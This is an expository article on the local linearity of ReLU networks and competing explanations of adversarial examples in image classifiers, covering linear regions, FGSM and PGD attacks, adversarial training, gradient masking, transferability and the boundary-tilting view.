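# Local linearity of ReLU networks and adversarial vulnerability

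## ReLU networks, linear regions and adversarial examples

A neural network that classifies images takes in a list of pixel brightness values and returns one score for each class it can recognise, such as "dog" or "truck". Many such networks use the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, a function that leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative numbers with zero. A ReLU network splits the space of possible inputs into a very large number of pieces, and on each piece the whole network is a linear function plus a constant.

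An otherwise accurate neural network may mislabel a photograph with high confidence if someone shifts every pixel by an amount too small for the eye to notice, in a carefully chosen direction. Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013), in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, named such inputs adversarial examples. They suspected that the cause was the high nonlinearity of deep networks, with adversarial examples sitting in low-probability "pockets" that ordinary data almost never reach. Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014), in *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, summed up the early explanations as "extreme nonlinearity" and argued the opposite. They held that networks are vulnerable because they are too linear, so that many tiny changes across thousands of input coordinates add up to a large change in the output. The 2013 experiments had already found adversarial examples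 for plain linear classifiers, which is hard to reconcile with the nonlinear explanation.

### Linear regions

A ReLU network is a stack of layers. Each hidden layer multiplies the vector it receives by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of constants (the biases), and applies

ReLU(z) = max(0, z)

to every coordinate of the result. The output layer multiplies and adds but leaves out the ReLU. Each coordinate of a hidden layer is a neuron. A neuron is on when the number z that enters its ReLU is positive, and off otherwise. The on/off states of all the neurons for a given input make up that input's activation pattern.

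Fix the activation pattern and the nonlinearity disappears. An "on" neuron passes its number through unchanged and an "off" neuron outputs zero, and both of those are linear operations. Croce, Andriushchenko and Hein (2018), in *Provable Robustness of ReLU networks via Maximization of Linear Regions*, write out the function that remains. For a network with two hidden layers, let W₁, W₂ and W₃ be the weight matrices, and let D₁ and D₂ be diagonal matrices with a 1 for each neuron that is on and a 0 for each neuron that is off. Then

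f(x) = W₃ D₂ W₂ D₁ W₁ x + a = V x + a,

where the vector a collects everything that comes from the biases. A function of the form Vx + a is affine, though people in machine learning usually just say linear.

A linear region is the set of all inputs that share one activation pattern. As long as the earlier layers keep their states, a neuron's input z is an affine function of x, so the condition that the neuron keeps its own state is a single linear inequality. The region is the set of inputs that satisfy all these inequalities, one per neuron, which makes it a convex polytope. Because the region is convex, every point on the straight line between an original input and a perturbed one has the same activation pattern whenever the two endpoints do. *Towards Robust, Locally Linear Deep Networks* (Lee, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2019) uses this to check a whole line segment by testing only the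 perturbed input.

In *Deep ReLU Networks Have Surprisingly Few Activation Patterns*, Hanin and Rolnick (2019) call the set of inputs that share an activation pattern an activation region, and reserve "linear region" for a connected set on which the gradient does not jump. The two can differ, for example when every neuron in some layer is off. Many patterns in the other layers then yield the same constant output, and their regions merge. For typical weights the two nearly coincide, and Croce and colleagues and Lee and colleagues both use "linear region" for the set of inputs with one pattern.

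In *On the Number of Linear Regions of Deep Neural Networks*, Montúfar, Pascanu and colleagues (2014) note that a network with N neurons has at most 2ᴺ linear regions, and show that with suitable weights the number can grow exponentially with depth. Typical networks have far fewer regions than this maximum. Hanin and Rolnick proved a bound on the average number of regions per unit of volume, over random weights, that depends on the number of neurons and the input dimension but not on depth. In their experiments on MNIST, a set of images of handwritten digits, the count changed little during training. These results don't determine how far a particular image lies from the edge of its region. A large count also doesn't prove strong nonlinearity, because many regions can have similar affine functions. *Optimization with Region-Reduced ReLU Neural Networks* (2026) cites an analysis that found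 this among nearby regions of trained networks.

### What counts as an adversarial example

The output layer returns a score for each class, called a logit, and the network predicts the class with the largest logit. The margin is the logit of the correct class minus the largest of the other logits. It is positive when the network is right and zero on the decision boundary. For training, the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The cross-entropy loss is the negative logarithm of the probability of the correct class, so the loss rises as that probability falls. The input gradient is the vector of partial derivatives of the loss, or of a logit, with respect to the input coordinates.

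Inside a linear region, the gradient of every logit is constant. The gradient of the loss is not quite constant, because softmax and the logarithm are nonlinear. Its length can change within the region, and so can its direction if there are more than two classes.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, define an adversarial example as an input that is close to a natural image, under some chosen distance, but that the network misclassifies. The two most common distances are the l∞ norm, which is the largest change to any single coordinate, and the l2 norm, which is the Euclidean length of the change. The perturbation budget, ε, is the largest change an attacker may make. An l∞ budget of 8/255, common for small colour images, lets the attacker change every pixel value by up to 8 on the usual scale from 0 to 255. A change that is small in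 l∞ can be large in l2. An image from CIFAR-10, a standard set of 32-by-32 colour pictures, has 3,072 coordinates, and changing all of them by 8/255 gives an l2 norm of about 1.74, roughly 55 times the l∞ norm.

For a linear classifier there is a closed formula for the smallest change that reaches the decision boundary. With two classes it is

distance = |f(x)| / ‖∇f(x)‖,

where f is the margin and the norm in the denominator is the dual of the norm that measures the change. For l2 changes the dual norm is again Euclidean length, and for l∞ changes it is the sum of the absolute values of the slopes. With more than two classes, one applies the formula to each rival class and takes the smallest result. For ReLU networks in general the same problem is NP-hard, so no known method solves it efficiently in every case, and attackers settle for approximations.

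### Attacks and adversarial training

The cheapest approximation treats the loss L as if it were linear around x. Goodfellow and colleagues replace L(x + δ) with L(x) + δ · ∇L(x) and look for the change δ that makes this as large as possible without moving any coordinate by more than ε. The answer is to move every coordinate by the full ε, up where the slope is positive and down where it is negative:

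x′ = x + ε · sign(∇L(x)).

This is the fast gradient sign method (FGSM), which needs one gradient. For logistic regression, a linear classifier with two classes, it finds the worst possible change exactly. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2020) point out in *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* that it also does so for a deep network if the gradient of the loss is constant over the whole box of allowed changes.

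Projected gradient descent, or PGD, depends less on that condition. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, made it the standard strong attack. PGD takes a step of size α, recomputes the gradient at the new point, and steps again:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α · sign(∇L(xᵗ)) ).

The operation Π pulls the point back into the allowed box whenever a step takes it outside. Attackers usually run PGD from several random starting points. Mądry and colleagues ran it from 100,000 starting points around each of several images and found that the final losses clustered tightly, although the final points lay far apart. They took this as a sign that methods using only gradients will not find inputs with much higher loss than PGD does.

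The same paper casts the defence as a min-max problem:

minimise over the weights θ: the average over the data of [ max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here y is the correct label. In this method, called adversarial training, the inner maximisation is an attack on the current network, and the outer minimisation is ordinary training on the inputs the attack finds. Goodfellow and colleagues had already trained on an equal mix of the losses on clean and FGSM inputs. Mądry and colleagues used PGD for the inner problem, which requires roughly one extra backward pass per attack step.

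Robust accuracy is the share of test inputs that a network still classifies correctly under a stated attack and perturbation budget. The best CIFAR-10 network of Mądry and colleagues reached 46% against PGD. Such figures may overstate robustness, since a stronger attack may find adversarial examples that a weaker one missed.

Some defences look strong because of gradient masking, where adversarial examples exist within the perturbation budget but the gradients do not lead an attack to them. Athalye and colleagues examined nine defences from a single 2018 conference and found that seven relied on gradient masking. New attacks broke six of the seven completely and the other partially. The paper lists warning signs of gradient masking, including one-step attacks that succeed more often than multi-step attacks, and attacks with an unlimited budget that still fail on some images. The adversarially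 trained networks of Mądry and colleagues showed no such signs.

*Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) diagnoses gradient masking in a newer defence by plotting its loss around an image. The loss surface was "spiky", with many local minima. Switching off the defence's random preprocessing smoothed the surface considerably but left one significant local minimum.

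Qin, Martens and colleagues (2019) observe in *Adversarial Robustness through Local Linearization* that gradient masking cannot happen if the loss is linear near the data, because the local gradient then predicts the loss correctly. A very nonlinear network, however, can look robust without being robust.

### A network with two neurons

A network small enough to work out by hand shows how these ideas fit together. Take two inputs and two ReLUs,

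f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) − ReLU(x₂ − 0.5),

and let the sign of f decide the class. At the point (1, 0.4) the first neuron receives 0.6 and is on. The second receives −0.1 and is off. So f = 0.6, and the gradient is (1, −1).

Each neuron switches along a line, and the distance from the point to that line is the absolute value of the neuron's input divided by the length of that input's gradient. This distance is 0.6/√2 = 0.424 for the first neuron and 0.1 for the second, so the second neuron's line is the nearest edge of the region. Inside the region f equals x₁ − x₂, and the linear formula also gives a distance of 0.424 to the decision boundary. But the path there crosses the line x₂ = 0.5, where the second neuron turns on. Beyond that line f equals x₁ − 2x₂ + 0.5, and its gradient is (1, −2). The true nearest point on the decision boundary is (0.86, 0.68), at a distance of 0.7/√5 = 0.313.

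| Distance from (1, 0.4) | l2 | l∞ |
|---|---|---|
| To the edge of the linear region | 0.100 | 0.100 |
| To the decision boundary, by the local linear formula | 0.424 | 0.300 |
| To the decision boundary, true value | 0.313 | 0.233 |

Croce and colleagues prove that the local formula gives the exact answer when the decision boundary is nearer than the edge of the region. Here the edge is nearer, so their result guarantees only that the class cannot change within 0.1. Formal verification builds on guarantees of this type. The local formula overestimates robustness in this example. With an l∞ budget of 0.25, it predicts that f falls only to 0.1, but FGSM moves the point to (0.75, 0.65), where f is −0.05 and the class flips.

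The network is exactly linear around (1, 0.4) only out to a distance of 0.1. Exact local linearity requires an input and all its allowed perturbations to lie in one linear region, so it fails at a budget of 0.25. But the gradient beyond the region's edge, (1, −2), is not very different from the gradient inside it, (1, −1). The signs match, so FGSM still picks the worst direction, and only its estimate of the distance needed is wrong. This is approximate local linearity, which means that the gradient changes little over the allowed perturbations, however many regions they cross.

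Sotoudeh and Thakur (2019), in *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks*, first tested whether an image and its FGSM version lie in the same linear region. They then recognised that the linear explanation of adversarial examples requires only that the gradient stay "reasonably constant" between the two.

Two measures put a number on the approximate version. Qin and colleagues take the largest gap, over all allowed changes, between the true loss and its linear prediction:

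γ(ε, x) = max over ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε of | L(x + δ) − L(x) − δ · ∇L(x) |.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion instead measure gradient alignment, the average cosine of the angle between the loss gradient at x and the gradient at a random point of the box. It equals 1 when the loss is linear over the box and is near 0 when the gradients are almost perpendicular. In the example, with f in place of the loss and a budget of 0.25, the largest gap is 0.15 and the average cosine is about 0.985.

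Changing the second term of the network from −ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) to +3·ReLU(x₂ − 0.5) leaves the regions exactly the same, so region size alone cannot distinguish the two networks. The edge is still 0.1 away, but the gradient beyond it is now (1, 2), whose cosine with (1, −1) is −0.32. An FGSM step of 0.25 lands at a point where f is 0.55, barely below the starting value of 0.6, although f falls to 0.25 at (0.75, 0.5) in the same box. PGD ends up close to that lower value because it recomputes the gradient after each small step.

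A stable gradient does not guarantee robustness either, because, as Lee and colleagues stress, it can be large or small. A steep linear function, for example, has a constant gradient, but a tiny change in input can be enough to cross its decision boundary.

### Three questions about linearity

Whether linearity explains adversarial examples depends on the answers to three questions about trained networks. How large are the linear regions around real data compared with a perturbation budget such as 8/255? When an attack crosses many regions, does the gradient stay steady across them, as in the first toy network, or change direction, as in the altered one? Does linearity near the data hurt or help robustness?

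The literature appears to conflict on whether linearity makes networks vulnerable. Goodfellow and colleagues blame linearity for the vulnerability, while Qin and colleagues and Andriushchenko and Flammarion deliberately train networks to be more linear near the data and obtain more robust ones. Work on linear regions also suggests that linearity helps. In *On the Local Complexity of Linear Regions in Deep ReLU Networks*, Patel and Montúfar (2024) start from experiments by Humayun and co-authors in which the number of regions near the training data dropped sharply late in training, as the networks became more robust. They define local complexity as the average density of region edges near the data, and prove that it gives an upper bound on the network's total variation, a measure of how much its output changes across the data. Fewer edges near the data thus go with a function that varies less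 there, which could plausibly make the network more robust.

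## The argument that networks are too linear

In 2014, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy made three claims that are easy to confuse: that linear behaviour in a high-dimensional space is enough to make a classifier vulnerable to adversarial examples, that linearity is the main cause of this vulnerability in deep networks, and that more nonlinear networks would resist attack. A few lines of algebra prove the first claim. The other two rest on experiments, most of them with handwritten digits.

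### How small changes add up

Take a classifier with the linear score w · x + b, and let an attacker change each of the n input coordinates by at most ε. If the attacker adds a vector η to the input, the score changes by

w · η = w₁η₁ + w₂η₂ + … + wₙηₙ.

Each term depends on one coordinate, so the attacker can maximise the terms separately. The largest possible value of wᵢηᵢ is ε|wᵢ|, so the best perturbation is η = ε · sign(w), the FGSM step with w as the gradient. It raises the score by ε times the sum of the absolute weights. If m is the average absolute weight, then

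shift = ε · m · n.

The shift grows in proportion to n, while the l∞ norm of the perturbation stays at ε. Suppose m is 0.01. For a CIFAR-10 image, with n = 3,072 and ε = 8/255, the score moves by about 0.96. A colour image of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size for photograph classifiers, has 150,528 coordinates, so half that ε, 4/255, moves the score by about 23.6. Even a change of 1/255, the smallest an ordinary 8-bit image can record, moves it by about 5.9. Goodfellow and colleagues argue that a sensible classifier should ignore changes below that precision, since the image file discards them anyway.

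Random noise of the same size has a much smaller effect. If the sign of each ηᵢ is random, most of the terms cancel, and for weights of equal size the typical shift is only ε · m · √n, or 0.017 for the small image and 0.061 for the large one. The chosen perturbation produces a shift √n times as large, about 55 times for the small image and 388 times for the large one, which is why a classifier can withstand random noise and still fail under attack.

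The comparison between the two image sizes keeps m at 0.01, but critics dispute that trained weights stay that large as images grow. The trend does appear in experiments. In *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control*, Malekzadeh Goradel, Pancino and colleagues (2026) shrank the same photographs to several resolutions and found the larger versions easier to attack. They leave open whether the cause is the geometry and the data or the networks' architecture.

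Goodfellow and colleagues illustrated the linear case with logistic regression trained to tell 3s from 7s in MNIST. Its error rate was 1.6% on clean images. With ε = 0.25, on a scale where black and white are 0 and 1, it rose to 99%. With labels y of +1 and −1, the worst perturbation lowers the margin y(w · x + b) by ε‖w‖₁, where ‖w‖₁ is the sum of the absolute weights. Training on worst-case inputs therefore means minimising the average of

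log(1 + exp(ε‖w‖₁ − y(w · x + b))).

Adversarial training of a linear model resembles adding a penalty on ‖w‖₁ to the loss, except that the penalty fades once the margins are large. Shrinking the weights is about all a linear model can do to resist adversarial perturbations, because it can't be flat around every training image and still give different classes different scores. A network with a hidden layer can represent such a function if it has enough neurons, so Goodfellow and colleagues thought it "somewhat misguided" to single out deep networks for criticism.

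### From linear classifiers to deep networks

The algebra for linear classifiers applies to a deep network only if the network behaves almost linearly. Goodfellow and colleagues thought it did, because engineers choose components that are easy to train, and these tend to be nearly linear. Their paper concludes that "models that are easy to optimize are easy to perturb." Training sends gradients backwards through every layer, and a unit passes back almost no gradient where its output is flat. A ReLU has slope 1 whenever its input is positive. A maxout unit outputs the largest of several linear functions of its input. An LSTM, a unit for sequences such as text, carries its memory forward mostly by addition. Even sigmoid units, which flatten at both ends, work best when practitioners keep them in their nearly linear middle range.

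In a network, the input gradient takes the place of w. Montanari and Wu (2022), in *Adversarial Examples in Random Neural Networks with General Activations*, restate the hypothesis as f(x) ≈ a + b · x over large parts of the input space. If we ignore the constant a, then for most inputs x of length √n, the score is about as large as the length of b, and a step of length 1 along b changes the score by that length. A perturbation roughly 1/√n as long as the input, or 2% for a CIFAR-10 image, should therefore be able to flip the class. The hypothesis predicts that adversarial examples should be common and that one gradient step should find them. Montanari and Wu prove that one gradient step does find them in networks with random weights.

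The 2014 experiments tested the same predictions on trained networks, using FGSM as the one-step attack. The linear baseline was softmax regression, a network with no hidden layers.

| Classifier | Data and budget | Error under FGSM | Average confidence when wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Softmax regression | MNIST, 0.25 | 99.9% | 79.3% |
| Maxout network | MNIST, 0.25 | 89.4% | 97.6% |
| Convolutional maxout network | CIFAR-10, 0.1 | 87.15% | 96.6% |

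A budget of 0.25 lets each pixel change by a quarter of the range from black to white, much more than is usually allowed on photographs. Goodfellow and colleagues defend this choice by arguing that MNIST pixels are nearly all either ink or blank, and that people can still read the altered digits. Preprocessing had rescaled the CIFAR-10 pixels, so a budget of 0.1 on those images is not a tenth of the brightness range.

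"Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples" also plots the ten logits for an image of a 4 as it moves along the FGSM direction, against ε. The curves were "conspicuously piecewise linear", and the network kept misclassifying the image over a wide range of ε. This is good evidence that adversarial examples don't lie in isolated pockets, at least for that image. It is weaker evidence for near-linearity than it seems, because the logits of any maxout or ReLU network are piecewise linear along any straight line. Near-linearity depends on the bends being few and slight, and one plot of one digit can't establish that for networks in general.

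The same paper reported evidence against two other explanations. The first was that adversarial examples come from the quirks of individual networks, in which case averaging many networks should remove them. However, an ensemble of twelve maxout networks still had an error rate of 91.1% when the attack targeted the whole ensemble. The second was that networks are vulnerable because they learn only to separate digits, not what real digits look like. Goodfellow and colleagues tested one generative model, which does learn what real digits look like, and FGSM raised its error rate from 0.88% on clean digits to 97.5%. Neither test measures linearity, so they support the linear explanation only by weakening the alternatives.

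### What a successful one-step attack shows

Because FGSM relies on the gradient at a single point, its success looks like proof that this gradient holds over the whole box, but the inference is looser than that. Let f be the logit of some wrong class minus the logit of the correct one, so that the attacker wants to raise f. For a ReLU network, the change in f over a straight step η is exactly

f(x + η) − f(x) = ḡ · η,

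where ḡ is the average of the gradient along the path from x to x + η. A one-step attack does damage whenever the signs of the gradient at x match the signs of ḡ on clearly more than half of the coordinates. Suppose the entries of ḡ all have absolute value m and a share p of the signs match. The shift is then

(2p − 1) · ε · m · n.

In the example with 150,528 coordinates, full agreement gives 23.6. Agreement on 60% of the coordinates still gives 4.7, which could easily be enough to change the class. In high dimension, a one-step attack can therefore work even on a network whose gradient changes a good deal over the step.

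The proof by Montanari and Wu likewise needs approximate linearity only along the gradient direction, not in the whole neighbourhood. Sotoudeh and Thakur found that the FGSM direction crosses more linear regions than a random direction does, so a successful attack doesn't imply that the network applies the same affine function to the original and perturbed images.

The one-step attack's failures are more informative, because further steps would gain nothing if the loss were linear over the box. In *Backpropagating Linearly Improves Transferability of Adversarial Examples*, Guo, Li and Chen (2020) attacked VGG-19, a 19-layer convolutional network, on CIFAR-10 images with ε = 0.03 (about 8/255). FGSM succeeded on 66.68% of the images and its iterated version, I-FGSM, on 99.96%. So for about a third of the images, the box contained an adversarial example that the single step missed. In *Solving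 adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) consider this advantage of iterated attacks a problem for the linear theory and infer that local nonlinearity matters. They add that researchers still do not agree on why adversarial examples exist.

The same figures also show that a single gradient evaluation was enough for a successful attack on two images in three. The gradient at the image evidently gives a lot of information about the network's behavior in the rest of the box, though not all of it. FGSM results alone are therefore consistent with a network that is only roughly linear at the distance of an attack, and they give little information about how rough the approximation is.

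### Why one example fools several networks

Adversarial examples often transfer, meaning that an image altered to fool one network also fools another with a different architecture or different training images. Goodfellow and colleagues thought that extreme nonlinearity could not explain this, since there is no obvious reason for several very irregular functions to misclassify the same unusual points. On the linear view, a perturbation only needs to be large enough and have a positive dot product with the gradient. Adversarial examples then fill broad regions, and two networks' regions are likely to overlap.

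Different networks also tend to assign the same wrong class to an adversarial example. Goodfellow and colleagues proposed that this happens because the networks all resemble the linear classifier learned from the same data. Such a classifier has much the same weights whichever subset of the data it is trained on, so a perturbation that lines up with one network's weights also lines up with the others'.

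They tested this on MNIST by generating adversarial examples for a deep maxout network and passing the ones that fooled it to two shallow classifiers, softmax regression and a radial basis function (RBF) network. An RBF network is highly nonlinear, because its score for a class is high only near a central point and falls off with distance from it. Softmax regression gave 54.6% of the images the same wrong class as the maxout network did, and the RBF network did so for 16.0%. Much of that gap comes from the two classifiers' different error rates. Counting only the images that each shallow classifier got wrong, softmax regression matched the maxout network 84.6% of the time and the RBF network matched it 54.3% of the time.

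The difference between 84.6% and 54.3% is what the linear account predicts, but 54.3% is still high, since guessing evenly among nine wrong digits would give about 11%. Goodfellow and colleagues noticed that the RBF network also matched softmax regression 53.6% of the time, and took this to mean that the RBF network has a strong linear component. Another possibility is that some digits look alike, so any decent classifier mistakes a 4 for a 9 more readily than for a 0. Goodfellow and colleagues conceded that their hypothesis does not explain all the errors that transfer.

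Guo and colleagues applied the account to larger networks. They deleted the ReLUs from the last two blocks of VGG-19, briefly retrained the network to recover its accuracy, and used it to generate adversarial examples for three other networks. These examples transferred better than those from the original VGG-19. When they deleted the ReLUs without retraining, transfer improved for the iterated attack but fell for FGSM, probably because a network that classifies badly has gradients unlike those of its targets.

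That led them to linear backpropagation, in which the network computes its output as usual, but the attacker computes the gradient as if the ReLUs in the later layers were not there. In the formula for a linear region, this drops those layers' diagonal matrices of zeros and ones but keeps their weight matrices. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.03, the iterated attack's success rate on the three target networks rose from 62–65% to 90–92%. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, with ε = 0.05, the average success rate over five target networks rose from 38.64% to 75.53%.

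Guo and colleagues say that their first experiment "partially verified" the hypothesis, which seems fair. The networks under attack kept all their ReLUs, so the experiments don't show that linearity made them vulnerable. They do suggest that different networks have largely their linear part in common, and that the pattern of on and off neurons at one image is more specific to each network. At a distance of 0.03, the more linear gradient, though deliberately inexact, even improved the one-step attack on VGG-19 itself, from 66.68% to 92.50%.

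Results from much more nonlinear models also support this argument. Krotov and Hopfield (2017), in *Dense Associative Memory is Robust to Adversarial Inputs*, trained classifiers that compare an image with 2,000 learned patterns and raise each positive match to a fixed power. With power 2 the model is equivalent to a ReLU network, and with power 30 the best-matching pattern dominates. Clean error on MNIST was similar, at 1.51% for power 2 and 1.80% for power 30. The power-30 model correctly classified 97% of the adversarial images made for the models with powers 2 and 3. This was a weak test, because each image lay only one small step past the decision boundary of the model it was made for, and an attacker who wanted the images to transfer would have gone further. Habib Zadeh, Hosseini and Sra (2018), in *Deep-RBF Networks Revisited*, also found that relatively few adversarial examples transferred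 between convolutional networks and networks with RBF units in the last layer.

### Whether more nonlinear networks resist

The RBF network was the main evidence for the idea that nonlinear models would resist attack. Under FGSM with ε = 0.25 it misclassified 55.4% of the MNIST test images, but its average confidence in those mistakes was 1.2%, against 60.6% on clean images. Goodfellow and colleagues called such networks "naturally immune" in the sense that their confidence drops sharply when they are fooled, although a 55.4% error rate is not immunity by the usual definition. The shallow network was also a poor classifier, and they could not train the deeper versions they tried. Every model nonlinear enough to withstand the attack had a high error rate on its own training set.

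In *Verifying the Causes of Adversarial Examples* (2020), Li, Fan and colleagues trained MNIST networks with different amounts of weight decay, a penalty that keeps weights small, and attacked them with FGSM. Under attack, the confidence curves for different amounts of weight decay were clearly separated, but the accuracy curves crossed repeatedly as ε grew. Li and colleagues concluded that linearity is tied to high confidence on adversarial examples, but that the accuracy results don't show that it causes the errors. Weight decay is an imperfect way to vary linearity, though, because it makes a ReLU network less steep but leaves it just as piecewise linear.

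Adversarial training further complicates the argument that networks are too linear. When Goodfellow and colleagues trained a maxout network on a mix of clean and FGSM images, its error on FGSM images fell from 89.4% to 17.9%. Training with random noise of the same size left the error at 86.2% or 90.4%, depending on the kind of noise. The 17.9% applies only to the attack used in training, and the network's average confidence on the images it still misclassified was 81.4%. But the network used the same piecewise linear units throughout, so whatever resistance it gained came from the training.

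A few researchers took the conjecture at its word and built networks out of strongly nonlinear units. de Alfaro (2018), in *Neural Networks with Structural Resistance to Adversarial Attacks*, used units with the output

exp(−maxᵢ (uᵢ(xᵢ − wᵢ))²),

where w is a central point and the numbers uᵢ set how much each coordinate counts. At any input, only the coordinate with the largest scaled distance affects the output. Many small changes can't add up within a unit, and the factor n drops out of the calculation. On MNIST these networks kept over 90% accuracy under attacks that cut ReLU networks to below 2%, at the price of some clean accuracy (96.96% against 98.62%). Ordinary gradient descent reached only about 85%, so de Alfaro trained them with artificial derivatives in place of the true ones. The difficulty is the one that Goodfellow and colleagues had predicted, and it is also a reason for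 caution about the result. The units are nearly flat far from their centres, and flatness that stalls training may also cause gradient masking.

Buckman, Roy, Raffel and Goodfellow proposed thermometer encoding in 2018 as a defence that breaks the linearity of networks at the input. It replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, so that with ten levels 0.66 becomes 1111110000. On CIFAR-10 with ε = 0.031, they measured 50% accuracy under attack without adversarial training and 80% with it. Athalye and colleagues found that the encoding had only broken the gradients that attacks use. They kept the encoding when computing the network's output but replaced its steps with smooth ramps when computing gradients. This reduced accuracy to 0% without adversarial training and 30% with it, compared with roughly 50% for adversarial training without any encoding.

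Other nonlinear designs have had mixed results. *Robust Deep Neural Networks Inspired by Fuzzy Logic* (2019) tested elliptical units, which are nonlinear everywhere, and min-out units, which output the smallest of several linear functions, on MNIST. Replacing min-out units with elliptical ones brought no improvement on four of five robustness measures. Min-out raised one measure from 0.03 to 0.16, while maxout made little difference. Min-out and maxout are both piecewise linear, so linearity can't account for the gap between them. The success of Krotov and Hopfield's high-power models may not generalise. *Memory as an Energy Landscape* (2026), a review of this family of models, warns against extending that success to any network with high-degree activations.

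The most recent candidates are Kolmogorov-Arnold networks, which replace fixed activation functions with smooth curves learned from the data. *KAN-Robust-Bench* (Meymani and Razavi-Far, 2026) surveys conflicting comparisons with conventional networks. On MNIST, one group found a Kolmogorov-Arnold network more vulnerable to FGSM and PGD than a conventional one. Another, working across six image datasets, found convolutional versions generally more robust than ordinary convolutional networks of similar size. A third found an advantage in classifying time series and attributed it to a lower Lipschitz constant, which limits how fast the output can change but does not measure how linear the network is.

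## The argument that training, not linearity, puts the boundary close to the data

An attack succeeds only when it shifts the score by more than the score's size, and the ε · m · n formula gives only the shift. Tanay and Griffin (2016), in *A Boundary Tilting Perspective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples*, pointed out that the score w · x is also a sum of n terms. If weights and pixel values keep the same distribution as images get larger, the score can grow in proportion to n, as the shift does. The ratio between them then stays constant, so dimension does not explain the vulnerability. Something else must bring the decision boundary close to the data. In several later theorems, the cause is how gradient descent sets the weights.

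### Whether dimension matters

Tanay and Griffin enlarged the 3s and 7s of MNIST from 28 by 28 pixels to 200 by 200, which raised the input dimension from 784 to 40,000, and added a little noise to both versions. They trained a linear support vector machine (SVM), a classifier fitted to separate the classes with as wide a gap as possible, on each version. Both SVMs had an error rate of 2.7%. Fooling them on 99% of the test digits took an l2 perturbation of 4.6 for the small images and 31 for the large ones. Both are a root-mean-square change of about 0.16 per pixel, so by this measure the larger images were no easier to attack.

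They also constructed a linear problem without adversarial examples. Each image has 100 by 100 pixels, with random noise on the left half and solid black or solid white on the right. The SVM learned to ignore the left half and to weight all the pixels on the right about equally. Moving an image to the boundary means turning its whole right half grey, and a person would also place the grey image between the two classes. This classifier is exactly linear and has 10,000 inputs, so linearity and high dimension do not guarantee vulnerability.

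One reply is that m is the wrong thing to hold fixed. Multiplying every weight by ten makes the shift and the score ten times larger and changes no decision. It is fairer to fix the l2 norm of w at 1, because the score is then simply the distance to the boundary. If the weights follow a bell curve, their average absolute size is about 0.8/√n, so that

shift ≈ 0.8 · ε · √n.

This gives about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at 8/255 and about 4.9 for a 224-by-224 colour image at 4/255. The shift still grows with dimension, but as √n rather than n.

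The score needs the same treatment. Let c be the typical size of a pixel value, measured from the average grey, so that the image has length c√n. Let a be the cosine of the angle between w and the image. Leaving the bias aside, the score is a · c · √n, and

shift / score ≈ 0.8 · ε / (a · c).

The dimension has cancelled out, so it can matter only through a. When the weights follow a pattern that is present in the images, as they did for the enlarged digits, a does not depend on resolution, and Tanay and Griffin are right. When the weights are unrelated to the image, a is about 1/√n, and the ratio grows as √n. With c = 0.25 and ε = 8/255, the attack succeeds whenever a is below about 0.10, and a random direction in 3,072 dimensions typically has a cosine of only 0.018 with a given image. The dispute over dimension is therefore about how well trained weights line up with the data.

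In *First-order Adversarial Vulnerability of Neural Networks and Input Dimension*, Simon-Gabriel, Ollivier and colleagues (2018) agreed with Goodfellow and colleagues that adversarial vulnerability comes from the classifier and not the images, but corrected the rate at which it grows with the number of inputs, n. Engineers choose random starting weights whose variance is inversely proportional to n, so a typical weight shrinks as 1/√n. For ReLU networks with such weights, they proved that the sum of the absolute slopes of the loss with respect to the inputs grows as √n, whatever the arrangement of fully connected and convolutional layers. To first order, an FGSM step of size ε increases the loss by ε times that sum. The proof assumes that each ReLU switches off half of its inputs independently of the weights, which is roughly true before training.

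No theorem covers the trained networks, so Simon-Gabriel and colleagues measured them. They enlarged CIFAR-10 images from 32 pixels a side to 64, 128 and 256 by copying pixels, and trained convolutional networks with the same number of parameters at each size. Clean accuracy did not depend on image size, but the gradient norm still grew as √n, and vulnerability rose with it. Adversarial training with PGD slowed this growth, and removed it at about the strength where clean accuracy began to fall. The attacks had a budget of only 0.08% of the pixel range, a fifth of one brightness level, so the result is good evidence about the trend but not about attacks of 8/255.

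They also found that during training the gradient norms fell on the training images and rose on the test images. Training past the point of lowest test loss raised accuracy slightly but greatly reduced robustness. These results support the linear explanation, since first-order effects accounted for most of the vulnerability they measured. The results also support Tanay and Griffin, because the size of the gradient depended on how long and how strictly the network was trained.

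Enlarging the images made the convolutional networks more vulnerable but not the SVM. Enlarging an image adds no information about the digit or object in it, so the difference probably lies in how the two methods set their weights. SVM training favors small weights, and the smallest solution divides a pixel's weight equally among its copies. A network starts from random weights that treat the copies differently, and training on the images may do little to remove these differences.

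### Boundary tilting

Tanay and Griffin's own explanation starts from the fact that images occupy only a thin part of the input space. A decision boundary has to separate the classes within that part, but it also extends beyond it, where the training data barely constrain its direction. In what they call boundary tilting, the boundary leans until it lies at a small angle to the data, so every image is close to it even though the classes are far apart.

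Suppose that all the data lie on the horizontal axis, with one class at (1, 0) and the other at (−1, 0). The classifiers x₁ and x₁ + 10x₂ give every data point the same score, so no test on clean data can distinguish them. The boundary of x₁ is vertical and lies 1 unit from each point, while the boundary of x₁ + 10x₂ is almost horizontal and passes within 0.1 of each point.

Real data usually vary at least a little in the direction of the tilt, so tilting the boundary changes some predictions, but the fraction can be tiny. Tanay and Griffin calculated it for normally distributed data with a variance of 1 in one direction and one millionth in another. Tilting the boundary from 9 to 81 degrees changes the predicted class of only 0.2% of the points, but brings the boundary about six times closer to a typical point.

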